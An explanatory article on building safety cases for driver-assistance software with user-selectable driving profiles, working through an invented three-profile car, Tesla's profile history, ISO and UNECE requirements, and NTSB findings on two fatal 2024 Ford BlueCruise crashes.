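# Safety cases for driver-assistance software with adjustable driving settings

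## What driver-assistance software, user settings and safety cases are

Driver-assistance software steers a car and controls its speed while a person in the driver's seat supervises. Many systems on sale also let that person choose how far above the speed limit the car may go, how closely it follows other vehicles, and how readily it changes lanes. A setting is anything the user can change that alters how the system drives, when the user may engage it, or how it monitors the driver. A profile is a named group of settings that the user selects all at once. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

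A hypothetical car with three profiles, Calm, Normal and Fast, is driving on a divided highway with a 60 mph limit. In Calm, the speed offset (the margin by which the user lets the system exceed the limit it has detected) is zero, and the following gap (the time between the car ahead passing a point and the user's car reaching it) is 2.5 seconds. At 60 mph the car covers 88 feet a second, so it stays 220 feet behind the car ahead. In Fast, the offset is 15 mph and the gap is 1.0 second. The same car, with the same software on the same road, now travels at 75 mph, or 110 feet a second, and stays 110 feet behind the car ahead. The distance is halved, and the car has 56 per cent more kinetic energy to lose in a stop.

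The gap also determines how long the supervising driver has to step in. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard to a standstill and the software does not respond. If both cars start at the same speed and can brake equally hard, the driver must start braking within the gap time to avoid a collision. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to notice and reach the pedal stops in time in Calm but hits the car ahead in Fast. This raises the question of whether a manufacturer can make one safety claim that covers both settings.

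### What the software does and what it leaves to the driver

The usual terms for driving automation come from SAE International, an engineering society that defines six levels. At Level 0, the software only warns or intervenes for a moment. At Level 1 it handles steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both, but the person is still driving. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public-education handout, reproduces SAE's chart, according to which the user of a Level 2 feature is driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". From Level 3 upwards, the person is not driving while the system is engaged. A Level 3 system may still prompt the person to take over, a Level 4 system needs no human driver within its limited conditions, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. From here on, "driver-assistance systems" means Level 2 systems.

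The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle rules European authorities apply, bases the same distinction on which situations a system can handle. Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), only an automated system of Level 3 or above may let the driver disengage, because only such a system can handle every situation reasonably expected within its operating conditions, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic its makers designed it for. A driver-assistance system handles common situations and leaves the rest to the driver. Its safety therefore depends on the driver's attention, which the safety case has to cover.

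Ford's BlueCruise is a useful example of how the software components fit together. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, examined it closely after two fatal crashes in 2024 and published the details in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

With adaptive cruise control, the driver sets a cruising speed and a following distance. The software holds that speed while the lane is clear, slows behind a slower vehicle, and accelerates again once the way is open. Ford's "Intelligent" version also gets speed limits from a map and from road signs in the camera's view, and adjusts the cruising speed to match. The driver can set a tolerance of up to 20 mph above or below the limit. Lane centring steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. With both running, the car is at Level 2. A camera on the steering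 column tracks where the driver is looking. If the driver's eyes stay off the road, the system issues warnings and eventually slows the car.

Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that applies the brakes only when a collision is near and the driver has not reacted enough. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) does not count it as driving automation because a momentary intervention does not change the driver's role. A car at any level of automation may have it. But the 2021 edition makes clear that when a car drives unsupervised, avoiding crashes is part of the driving system's job.

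Emergency braking does not catch every obstacle that the other two functions miss, partly because of limits that depend on speed. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for vehicles that the sensors have never registered as moving when the car is traveling above 65 mph. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking suddenly for nothing endangers the traffic behind. Emergency braking still operates at those speeds, but only when radar and camera together yield high confidence that the obstacle is real. Ford told NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to reach that confidence in conditions like those of the two crashes, which happened at night and at high speed with a stationary car ahead.

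If the invented car had the same design, its cruise control would respond to a stopped car in Calm at 60 mph but not in Fast at 75 mph, which is above the 65 mph threshold. A driver who picked Fast might never learn this, because Ford's owner's manual warned of limits in general terms but did not mention this one.

Manufacturers and regulators also differ on how much driver assistance should depend on a car's other safety systems. In the Ford cars that NTSB examined, a driver could switch off emergency braking until the next start and keep using BlueCruise. UNECE requires emergency braking on any car with a driver-assistance system, forbids the system from suppressing that braking, and allows the system to activate only while the other safety systems are working.

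The SAE level doesn't reflect any of these differences. Calm and Fast are both Level 2, and so is the same car with emergency braking switched off. In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) note that drivers turn features on and off during a trip, so the automation in use changes while the car's official level stays the same. They argue that the automation in use matters more for day-to-day safety. Their concern is with whole features, but it extends fairly easily to settings. The level indicates who is responsible for watching the road, but not how much time that person has to react.

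### What a safety case is

BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary of automated driving, defines a safety case as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) has nearly the same wording. A safety case therefore has to be for a car put to a particular use in a particular place, rather than for a car in general, and a driver who changes the speed offset has changed the use.

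A safety case has three parts. The claim is a statement about safety that could turn out to be false. The evidence is whatever the manufacturer has measured, analysed or observed. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, and it explains why this evidence, if sound, makes that claim believable. For the invented car, a very small one might run:

- Claim: in Calm, on divided highways, the car is acceptably safe when traffic ahead brakes hard.
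- Argument: the software brakes by itself in nearly all such events, and in the rest a supervising driver has 2.5 seconds to start braking.
- Evidence: track tests at 60 mph behind a braking target, with the gap at 2.5 seconds.
- Evidence: simulator trials that time how long supervising drivers take to brake when the software does not.

To cover the Fast setting, the manufacturer can adapt the claim and the argument by changing only the setting's name and a number, but it needs new evidence. The existing track tests used the wrong speed and distance for Fast, and reaction times that fit comfortably within 2.5 seconds may not fit within 1.0 second. New tests might support the claim for Fast or show that it is false.

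So one claim can cover both profiles in either of two ways. It can be about the least favourable combination of settings that a driver can choose. If the claim holds there, it holds for the other combinations too, provided the manufacturer has correctly identified the least favourable one. Or it can be about an average over all the driving that customers do. That average depends on exposure, the miles or hours driven in each setting, so the claim can become false when customers change their habits, even if the software stays the same. An average can also hide a dangerous profile that few people use. If a manufacturer writes "the system is safe" without specifying which of the two it means, nobody can check the claim.

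### The main standards

ISO 26262 (second edition, 2018) deals with faults, such as a failed sensor or a software error that commands full steering on a straight road. The manufacturer works out what harm each malfunction could cause and designs safeguards in proportion to that harm. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) points out that the standard requires a safety case argument.

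ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the software handles a situation badly or because a person misuses it in a way the manufacturer could have foreseen. One example is a cruise control designed to ignore stopped cars when driving above 65 mph. Many hazards from driving settings are also of this kind, since a car that follows 1.0 second behind another in the Fast setting is working as specified.

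UL 4600 is the standard most directly about safety cases. It lists what the safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to cover. The latest edition is the third, published in March 2023. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) says that safety cases have become best practice for autonomous vehicles since UL 4600 was first published in 2020. But the standard's scope, set out in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes operation without human supervision.

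ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, including requirements for machine-learned components and the data used to train and test them. It matters most where hand-written rules have been replaced by a learned driving policy, which is a neural network that produces the driving behaviour directly. An engineer then has to measure the gap the car keeps to the vehicle ahead, because there is no rule in which to look it up.

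The most developed guidance on safety cases is for cars with no supervising driver, which leaves a gap for Level 2 systems. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) treats ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and uses UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 to fill in what is missing. A manufacturer of driver-assistance software can borrow the form of this guidance, but UL 4600 assumes no driver is supervising, so the manufacturer has to add claims about what the driver will notice, and how fast the driver will act, in each setting.

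### Who demands one

Whether a car needs official approval before sale depends on the market. In the European Union, an authority must approve a vehicle type before anyone may sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies its own cars, and the regulator checks them once they are on the road and can require a recall if it finds a safety defect. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, explained this difference when it approved Tesla's FSD Supervised for use in the Netherlands, after more than a year and a half of examination and tests on its track and on public roads. It added that the American and European versions of the software differ and are not directly comparable, so a safety case for one market cannot simply reuse test results and crash figures from the other.

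UNECE requires the manufacturer of a driver-assistance system to give the approval authority a file centred on a "safety concept", which describes the measures that keep the system safe both with and without a fault. The manufacturer must support it with an analysis of malfunctions, dangers that a fault-free system can create, foreseeable misuse by the driver, deliberate modification and cyber-attacks. The authority judges whether the explanation is "understandable, logical" and whether the manufacturer has completed suitable validation. It also tests the car on a track and on public roads and assesses the manufacturer's system for managing safety. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor the cars in use and report at least once a year. These requirements amount to a claim, an argument and evidence, even if the file is not called a safety case. The rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs,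 a service that tracks vehicle regulation, lists an April 2026 proposal that would make manufacturers describe what the car does if the driver is found to be disengaged during a manoeuvre.

A safety case must support a claim fixed in advance, that the system is free of unreasonable risk. UNECE defines unreasonable risk as risk above that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. This definition works for a system with a single way of driving, but less well for a car with several driving profiles, because it doesn't specify which manual driver to compare against. A "Fast" profile driving at 75 mph may look acceptable compared with a person who would have driven at 75 anyway, but poor compared with one who keeps to 60. The choice of driver matters a lot when the setting is a speed offset, a subject of dispute in Europe in 2026.

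On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle-rules forum adopted the first global regulation for cars that drive without supervision. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the regulation is built around a safety case and requires these cars to be at least as safe as a competent human driver.

American rules contain nothing comparable for Level 2. NTSB found that the four versions of the US transport department's automated-vehicle policy cover only Levels 3 to 5, and that no comprehensive guidelines or industry best practices exist for deploying a Level 2 system safely. It recommended that the department write guidelines, including maximum speeds that reflect what the whole system can handle, but its recommendations are not binding. For now, a manufacturer that prepares a safety case for its fastest profile in the United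 States does so because it follows ISO 26262 voluntarily or expects to need one after a crash.

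## Listing the settings and what each one changes in the software

Before a manufacturer can make a safety claim about the least favourable combination of settings, it has to know which combinations a driver can choose. It needs an inventory of everything the user can change, detailed enough for an engineer to work out what the car will do differently. The owner's manual is a natural starting point, but it is not enough on its own because it may describe a setting loosely or cover an older version of it.

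### Drawing up the inventory

One practical method is to make two lists and compare them. One person sits in the car and writes down every control that counts as a setting. Another goes through the code and lists every stored value that can differ between two cars running the same software. The lists should match. A control with no stored value probably does nothing. If a stored value has no control, either the manufacturer fixes it or the driver changes it without seeing it.

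Each entry needs to state the setting's range, its default, whether the choice is kept after a restart, and who can change it and when. The range gives the extremes to analyse. The default is what people get if they never open the menu. If the choice is kept after a restart, a driver may set off in a mode that somebody picked weeks ago.

Style settings change the speed offset, the following gap, and how readily the car changes lanes. The US edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, Tesla's manual chapter on its most capable driver-assistance system (FSD), describes a typical example. The driver picks one of five speed profiles, from Sloth to Mad Max, on the touchscreen or with a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, and can do so while the car is driving. The default is Sloth, the slowest. The car keeps the last choice for the next drive and stores it with that driver's other preferences.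 Some other settings reset between drives. In Tessie's *Version 2026.26.6.5* (2026), a copy of Tesla's release notes on an owners' data service, the traction-control mode returns to "Auto" at the start of each drive, even if the driver had chosen the mode for icy roads.

Autonomy settings change how much the system does without driver input. They include whether the driver must keep hands on the wheel, and whether the driver confirms a lane change or the system starts one by itself. FSD changes lanes without confirmation, unlike Tesla's older Navigate on Autopilot, and the driver can switch between FSD and the older functions only when the car is in Park. In the Netherlands edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the driver must also watch a video and pass a short quiz before using the system. Hands-free driving there depends on a cabin camera, which checks that the driver's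 eyes are on the road and that the hands are unoccupied. When the camera can't detect the hands, the car periodically prompts the driver to apply a little force to the wheel. The inventory should record what triggers these changes, because the car can enter and leave hands-free mode by itself.

Protection settings weaken or remove a safeguard. For example, Ford lets the driver switch off emergency braking until the next start. Tesla's *Speed Assist* describes an adjustable warning for exceeding the speed limit, which disappears after ten seconds and doesn't work where the car cannot determine the limit. Listing the safeguards that nobody can switch off, such as Tesla's cabin camera, is also useful because a safety case can rely on them in every configuration.

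Some controls are harder to classify. Pressing the accelerator while FSD is engaged makes the car go faster, and Tesla warns that the system may then fail to brake for obstacles. This is an override because it ends when the driver lifts their foot, but it changes the hazards as much as many settings do. Defaults can also vary. In the US manual, Brake Confirm, which requires the driver to press the brake pedal before the car sets off from Park under FSD, is on by default. Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), the release notes for a November 2025 update, lists the same feature as off by default. A list entry that omits the software version, market or hardware type may therefore be wrong for many of the cars on the road.

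### The three profiles of the invented car

The following fixed values for the invented car replace the rough figures used to introduce it. The car is on a divided highway with a 65 mph limit. Its speed offset is 0% of the detected limit in Calm, 10% in Normal and 30% in Fast.

| | Calm | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65 mph | 71.5 mph | 84.5 mph |
| Following gap | 2.0 s | 1.5 s | 1.0 s |
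| Distance to the car ahead | 191 feet | 157 feet | 124 feet |
| Lane changes | Driver confirms | Automatic | Automatic |

If the driver could choose each setting separately, three speeds, three gaps and two ways of changing lanes would give 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. Bundling the settings into three profiles reduces this to 3. Any switch outside the profiles multiplies the total. For example, letting the driver turn off emergency braking would double it to 36 with separate settings, or 6 with profiles.

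Bundling also removes some awkward combinations. If a driver combined Calm's speed with automatic lane changes, for example, the car might move at 65 mph into a lane where traffic is doing 80 and risk being hit from behind. Fast would be less exposed to that hazard, even though it has the most extreme value on every row of the table. So a manufacturer that offers all 18 combinations can't assume that the fastest and closest one is the worst in every situation, whereas a manufacturer that offers only 3 can examine each in full.

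### How a setting enters the software

The inventory also has to record how the software uses each setting the driver chooses, because two cars with the same menu can use the choice differently and so need very different evidence.

The simplest arrangement is a number in a rule. Suppose the invented car computes its highest permitted speed as

maximum speed = detected speed limit × (1 + offset)

and the menu allows only offsets of 0, 0.10 and 0.30. An engineer reads that line and checks that no other part of the program can command a higher speed. The engineer then knows that Fast will never command more than 84.5 mph where the software has detected a limit of 65. No amount of test driving could establish this for every road, and here none is necessary. The bound does depend on the detected limit being right. If the camera reads a 45 mph sign as 65, Fast may drive at 84.5 mph in a 45 mph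 zone, so the engineer still has to test how well the car reads signs.

A setting can also be a weight in a planner's cost function. A planner of this kind considers many possible ways to drive the next few seconds, gives each a cost, and picks the cheapest. Take a very small one that chooses only the following gap *g*, in seconds, and computes the cost as

cost = *w* × *g* + 1/*g*

The first term penalises long gaps and the second penalises short ones. Their sum is lowest when *g* equals 1/√*w*. A weight of 0.25 therefore gives Calm's gap of 2.0 seconds, 0.44 gives Normal's 1.5, and 1 gives Fast's 1.0.

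If an engineer adds a penalty of 0.5 × *g* for leaving room, to discourage other cars from cutting in, the gap with the lowest total penalty drops from 2.0 seconds to 1.15 in Calm and from 1.0 to 0.82 in Fast, even though the profiles haven't changed. A weight sets the importance of one term relative to the others, so its effect depends on all of them. The engineer can recalculate by hand in an example this small, but a real planner has many terms whose size changes with the traffic. The practical remedy is a hard rule, such as discarding any plan with a gap under 1.0 second. An engineer can then establish by inspection what the planner may choose, although a car that cuts in can still shorten the real gap.

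With a learned driving policy, the setting can be an extra input to the neural network, alongside the camera images, which engineers call conditioning. They might train the network on recordings of human driving labelled calm, normal or fast, and then feed it the label that matches the driver's choice. The network learns to drive roughly as people did under that label. But the connection between "fast" and 1.0 second is spread over millions of numbers set during training, so nobody can look it up.

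The remaining option is testing. If the invented car follows another vehicle in 3,000 independent trials and its gap never drops below 1.0 second, its engineers can be about 95 per cent confident that the gap would drop below that in fewer than one trial in 1,000. This evidence is useful but weaker than the bound from the rule, because it allows some failures and covers only situations like those in the trials. It also strictly applies only to the network they tested, since a setting with the same label may produce different driving after retraining.

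Research on conditioned driving models mostly measures how well a model captures a style. In *StyleDrive* (2025), Hao and colleagues labelled real-world driving data by style and gave the labels to several end-to-end driving models, which then matched human driving more closely. That result can both help and weaken a safety case, because a model that faithfully imitates aggressive drivers will also imitate their mistakes.

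Spoken requests don't have to go through a learned policy. In *Personalized Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (2024), Cui and colleagues used a language model to turn a passenger's spoken commands into controls for a real car. If a request to hurry becomes a new target speed, an ordinary rule can check that number before the car acts on it. But if the words go straight into the driving network, the setting can be any sentence a person might say, and no test programme can cover them all.

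One car can combine these arrangements. In the Netherlands, FSD shows a maximum speed based on the detected speed limit and a percentage offset that the driver selects. According to Tesla, this number limits the car's speed but doesn't determine it. The network decides how to drive, and a rule caps the speed. An engineer could in principle verify the cap by inspection, but gaps and lane changes would still need tests. However, an option named Contextual Max Speed lets the software adjust the maximum based on camera input. The inventory should record whether that adjustment can take the car above the driver's chosen offset.

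Electrek's *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' got me a speeding ticket* (2026) describes what can happen without such a cap. Its author, Fred Lambert, was using the Standard profile in Quebec when the car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone and a police officer stopped him. In the older software he set an offset of 15 km/h, which would have held the car to about 65 km/h. This is one driver's account, and Tesla's dashcam footage does not show which profile was active. The account is consistent with Tesla's description of Standard, which says the profile drives at "normal speed" and matches the flow of traffic. That description is too vague for a tester to show that a car has violated it.

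### Tesla's profiles from 2018 to 2026

Tesla has changed its style settings often, so an inventory of them needs dates. Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode* traces the name "Mad Max" to 2018, before FSD was available. It then applied only to changing lanes to gain speed, and the milder levels were "mild" and "average". Jalopnik's *Tesla Deploys 'Mad Max' Mode, Immediately Triggers NHTSA Investigation* reports that Tesla withdrew the mode after a public outcry, although Cristovao, describing a 2021 update for the site Not a Tesla App, still listed it among the lane-change levels. In 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told an audience that the more aggressive modes carried "a slight chance of a fender bender" when merging in heavy traffic, and presented this as a choice for the driver.

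The 2021 update to a test version of FSD introduced three profiles, Chill, Average and Assertive. Each adjusted following distance, acceleration and lane changes together. In Average and Assertive, the car could also roll through stop signs. InsideEVs pointed out that this was illegal, and Tesla later removed the behavior in a recall. InsideEVs also found the profiles hard to tell apart in normal driving.

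In October 2024, Tesla renamed the three profiles to Chill, Standard and Hurry and added a maximum speed offset, as Tesla Oracle's *FSD 12.5.6* describes. An earlier US edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* lists Standard as the default and defines the offset as a percentage over the detected speed limit. So for a time, American drivers chose a driving style and a maximum speed separately.

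According to Tesla's release notes, since version 14 in October 2025 the scroll wheel has selected a profile instead of a precise speed offset. More assertive profiles have a higher maximum speed, but the notes give no figure. The software works out its speed from the profile, the speed limit and the surrounding traffic, so the profile seems more likely to be a weight or a conditioning input than a fixed rule. Version 14 also added Sloth below Chill and, a little later, Mad Max above Hurry.

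Within weeks, some drivers reported on social media that cars using Mad Max exceeded speed limits, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, asked Tesla for information. It added that the person behind the wheel "is fully responsible for driving the vehicle", as Shepardson reported for Reuters. Tesla did not immediately answer Reuters, but it reposted a message that compared the mode to driving a sports car and recommended it to people running late.

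NHTSA was already investigating traffic violations by FSD more widely. As part of that investigation, it sent Tesla a letter, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), which lists 33 facts to supply about each incident. They include the software version, the type of violation and the car's speed at the first alert, but not the selected profile. The agency also asked for the cars' data logs, which may include the profile. If they don't, Tesla's answers will not show whether violations are more common in Mad Max than in Chill.

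In January 2026 Tesla made Sloth the default for new owners and defined all five profiles in its manual for the first time, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). Tesla's descriptions are short:

- Sloth drives under the speed limit.
- Chill uses slower lanes and makes minimal lane changes.
- Standard drives at normal speed and adjusts to the flow of traffic.
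- Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often.
- Mad Max drives faster than Hurry, again with more frequent lane changes.

Of the five settings, only Sloth has a limit that someone could check, and that limit has changed. A later edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes Sloth as driving "at or below" the speed limit. None of the five has a stated following gap.

Owners also report that a profile's behaviour changes from one update to the next. A tester at Teslarati complained that Hurry no longer went more than 10 mph over the limit and had performed better in previous versions. IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026) reports that some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. These are anecdotes, and traffic or road conditions may explain some of them. But if a profile's behaviour can change while its name and description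 stay the same, the inventory has to include measured speeds and gaps for every software version.

The profiles available to a Tesla driver in late 2026 depend on the car's location and the age of its computer. American drivers with recent hardware have all five. The Australian version that The Driven tested in June ran from Sloth to Hurry. For older hardware, the October release notes in Tessie's *2026.38.5.10 release notes & statistics* announce Sloth but do not mention Mad Max.

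In Europe the driver sets a percentage offset from the detected speed limit. The version that Dutch authorities approved allowed up to 50 per cent. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* that Tesla then agreed with the German transport ministry to lower this cap to 10 per cent and rename the software Tesla Assisted Driving. According to 枫叶群舞Puzza (2026) in *特斯拉完全自动驾驶名称被收回*, an update on 4 November applied the lower cap. On the invented car's 65 mph road, the old cap would permit 97.5 mph and the new one 71.5 mph, the same speed as Normal. Even the old cap would have held Lambert's car to 75 km/h.

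American owners are unlikely to get their numeric maximum-speed setting back. In August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, called maximum speed control an "anti pattern", an engineering term for a common but bad solution. He said Tesla was working to better learn each user's "implied preferences", as quoted in EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*. The car would infer its owner's preferred speed from how that person drives.

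A learned preference of this kind would still be a setting, since the user's actions change how the system drives. But it would have no menu entry and no obvious range, and the driver might not know its current value. If a family shared one driver profile, one member's habits could affect how the car drives for another. For a safety case, by far the easiest way to bound the learned preference would be for the manufacturer to set a fixed cap. *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* (Nedelea) reports that version 15 of FSD began to reach early-access users in November.

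### Whether drivers want a car that drives as they do

Elluswamy's plan assumes that people's own driving shows how they want to be driven. The research on this is mixed. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car to Drive Like You?* (2017), Basu and colleagues found that people tended to prefer a significantly more defensive style than their own. They also tended to pick the style they thought was theirs, but they actually drove more aggressively. If that holds in general, a system that copies its owner's speed will drive faster than the owner likes.

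Hartwich, Beggiato and Krems, in *Driving Comfort, Enjoyment and Acceptance of Automated Driving* (2018), found that younger drivers preferred a familiar driving style, while older drivers preferred an unfamiliar one. The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, since a group can prefer a style close to its own and still want it a little gentler. But both concern people whom the car is driving, and someone supervising a Level 2 system may want a longer gap to have time to react.

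Basu and colleagues also found that preferences varied with the driving situation, and Lambert's experience fits this. He is content with Standard on the highway, where it cruises at 111 km/h, but avoids it on 50 km/h streets. When one profile applies to every road, a driver like him has to change it during the drive or take over. Some owners in the IT之家 report take over, often switching the system off because it is driving at a speed they don't want.

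## Finding and sizing the hazards that each setting adds

Once engineers have inventoried what a driver can change and how the software uses each choice, they have to work out what harm each choice could lead to, how bad it would be, and how often the driver could prevent it. Driving settings mostly make familiar kinds of accident harder to avoid and more violent rather than creating new ones, so the analysis has to quantify both effects for each profile.

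A good hazard to start with is a car failing to slow for a stationary vehicle in its lane. Its size is simple enough to calculate by hand, and three people died in two such crashes involving Fords in early 2024.

### Rating one hazard in three profiles

Under ISO 26262, the standard on faults, engineers rate each hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often a car is in a situation where the fault would matter, not the miles or hours driven in a setting. Controllability runs from C0 to C3. C1 means at least 99 per cent of drivers would avoid harm, C2 means at least 90 per cent would, and C3 means fewer than 90 per cent would.

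The three ratings together determine how rigorous the engineering has to be. When none of them is zero, engineers can add up the digits. A total of 7 gives level A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the strictest. Below 7, ordinary quality management is enough.

Suppose a radar fault stops the invented car from detecting stationary vehicles. Severity is S3 in every profile, because hitting a stopped car at 65 mph without braking can easily kill. In a study of American crash data cited by the NTSB, Doecke and colleagues put the chance of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 per cent for an impact at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph. The car has 69 per cent more kinetic energy in Fast than in Calm, but both profiles are rated S3 because the scale goes no higher.

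Exposure is also the same in every profile. Most drivers probably meet a stopped vehicle in a moving highway lane a few times a year, which corresponds to E2. Even if few customers use Fast, its rating stays the same, because a person who always drives in Fast meets stopped cars as often as anyone else. ISO 26262 does not let engineers count how many cars have a system when they rate exposure, and the same reasoning applies to how many owners choose a profile.

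That leaves controllability, which depends on how far ahead the driver can see the stopped car and how much of that distance the car needs to stop:

stopping distance = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2 × *a*)

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the time before braking starts and *a* the deceleration. The table assumes a response time of 1.5 seconds and firm braking on a dry road at 7 m/s². The last row assumes that the driver first sees the stopped car from 160 metres away, roughly the sight distance at one of the Ford crashes.

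| | Calm | Normal | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 65 mph | 71.5 mph | 84.5 mph |
| Distance before braking starts | 44 m | 48 m | 57 m |
| Braking distance | 60 m | 73 m | 102 m |
| Total stopping distance | 104 m | 121 m | 159 m |
| Longest response time that avoids a crash | 3.4 s | 2.7 s | 1.5 s |

A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to respond stops in time in all three profiles, but only barely in Fast. NTSB cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that suggests a slightly longer glance away from the road can remove that margin. Drivers who had glanced inside the car for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds on average to respond to a sudden hazard, and none crashed. After glances of more than 1.6 seconds, the average response took 2.0 seconds and collisions were more frequent. The participants were driving manually, but any driver who needs 2.0 seconds would hit the stopped car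 in Fast and have well over a second to spare in Calm.

Suppose the manufacturer runs its own simulator trials, in which 99 per cent of drivers respond within 3.4 seconds, 93 per cent within 2.7 and about half within 1.5. Controllability is then C1 in Calm, C2 in Normal and C3 in Fast. The totals are 6, 7 and 8, so the same fault requires ordinary quality management in Calm, level A in Normal and level B in Fast. Since one radar serves all three profiles, the manufacturer has to build it to level B in every car, including those whose owners never select Fast.

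These ratings are coarse. A driver may steer around the stopped car instead of braking, and an exposure rating of E3 would move every profile up a level. The fixed response time is also a simplification. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) covers 2,031 real takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance disengaged. In 78.5 per cent of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. Drivers braked progressively harder as the vehicle ahead grew larger in their view, and this response was stronger at higher speeds and shorter gaps. The table assumes full braking as soon as the response time ends, which is probably optimistic, but a driver in Fast might brake more urgently than one in Calm.

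Sometimes the driver cannot see 160 metres ahead. If the stopped car comes into view at 104 metres, the driver in Calm just stops. In Fast the car uses up 57 of those metres before braking starts and has 47 left. Its speed at impact follows from

impact speed² = *v*² − 2 × *a* × braking distance available

and comes to about 62 mph. In Normal it is about 35 mph. The difference is so large because braking over a given distance removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed, so a car that starts faster loses fewer miles per hour over the same stretch. By the injury figures that NTSB cites, serious injury is unlikely in the Normal crash and much more likely in the Fast one.

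### The two Ford crashes

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was driving hands-free under BlueCruise in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. It was doing 74.7 mph in a 70 mph zone when it hit a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the lane, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight, lit and dry, and the Honda was in clear view from 1,300 feet away, about 12 seconds before the crash. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered.

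The Ford's driver had been following directions to a charging station on the car's screen. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for about one second, and no glance lasted longer than 0.4 seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was his distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It listed the Honda's position in the lane and the failure of Ford's system to detect the Honda as contributing factors. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times that at which Texas presumes impairment, which may be why he had stopped there.

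Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E in hands-free mode was travelling at about 72 mph through a work zone on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The posted limit there was 45 mph, down from the usual 55. A Prius in the left lane had broken down, and the driver of an Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and pushed it into the Prius. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius both died.

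NTSB estimated the Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, against a legal limit of 0.08, and found that cannabis may have worsened her impairment. She was also probably looking at a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the monitoring camera could not distinguish this from looking at the road. NTSB attributed the crash mainly to her impairment and distraction. It also named two contributing factors related to speed. She was driving about 27 mph over the speed limit, and Ford had not properly integrated its speed management with BlueCruise, so the system permitted this.

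The stopping-distance formula gives a rough idea of how much speed mattered. In San Antonio the Ford needed about 130 metres to stop and an attentive driver had almost 400, so the extra 4.7 mph made little difference. In Philadelphia the Ford needed 123 metres to stop from 72 mph, and the curve of the road allowed a view of about 160, so an attentive driver with that whole view could have stopped. But another car may have hidden the Elantra until it swerved out of the lane shortly before the crash. If that left only 80 metres, a driver at 45 mph would still have stopped with about 20 metres to spare, while one at 72 mph would have hit the Elantra at about 55 mph.

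NTSB concluded that at 45 mph, the car's collision warning and emergency braking would also have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or reduce the force of the Philadelphia crash. It based this on the Mach-E's performance in tests at lower speeds. In the crash, the radar and camera together first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale where emergency braking requires 5.

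The role of the speed setting is less clear. The San Antonio car was within the 20 mph tolerance of Ford's Intelligent cruise control, but its recorders did not store whether the function was on. In Philadelphia the function was almost certainly off, since the car was travelling at 72 mph, more than 20 mph over the posted limit of 45 mph. The driver seems to have been using ordinary cruise control, which does not take the speed limit into account. Even with Intelligent cruise control on, the maximum tolerance would have allowed 65 mph in the work zone. The NTSB therefore criticised Ford for making the function optional during BlueCruise and for allowing such a wide tolerance.

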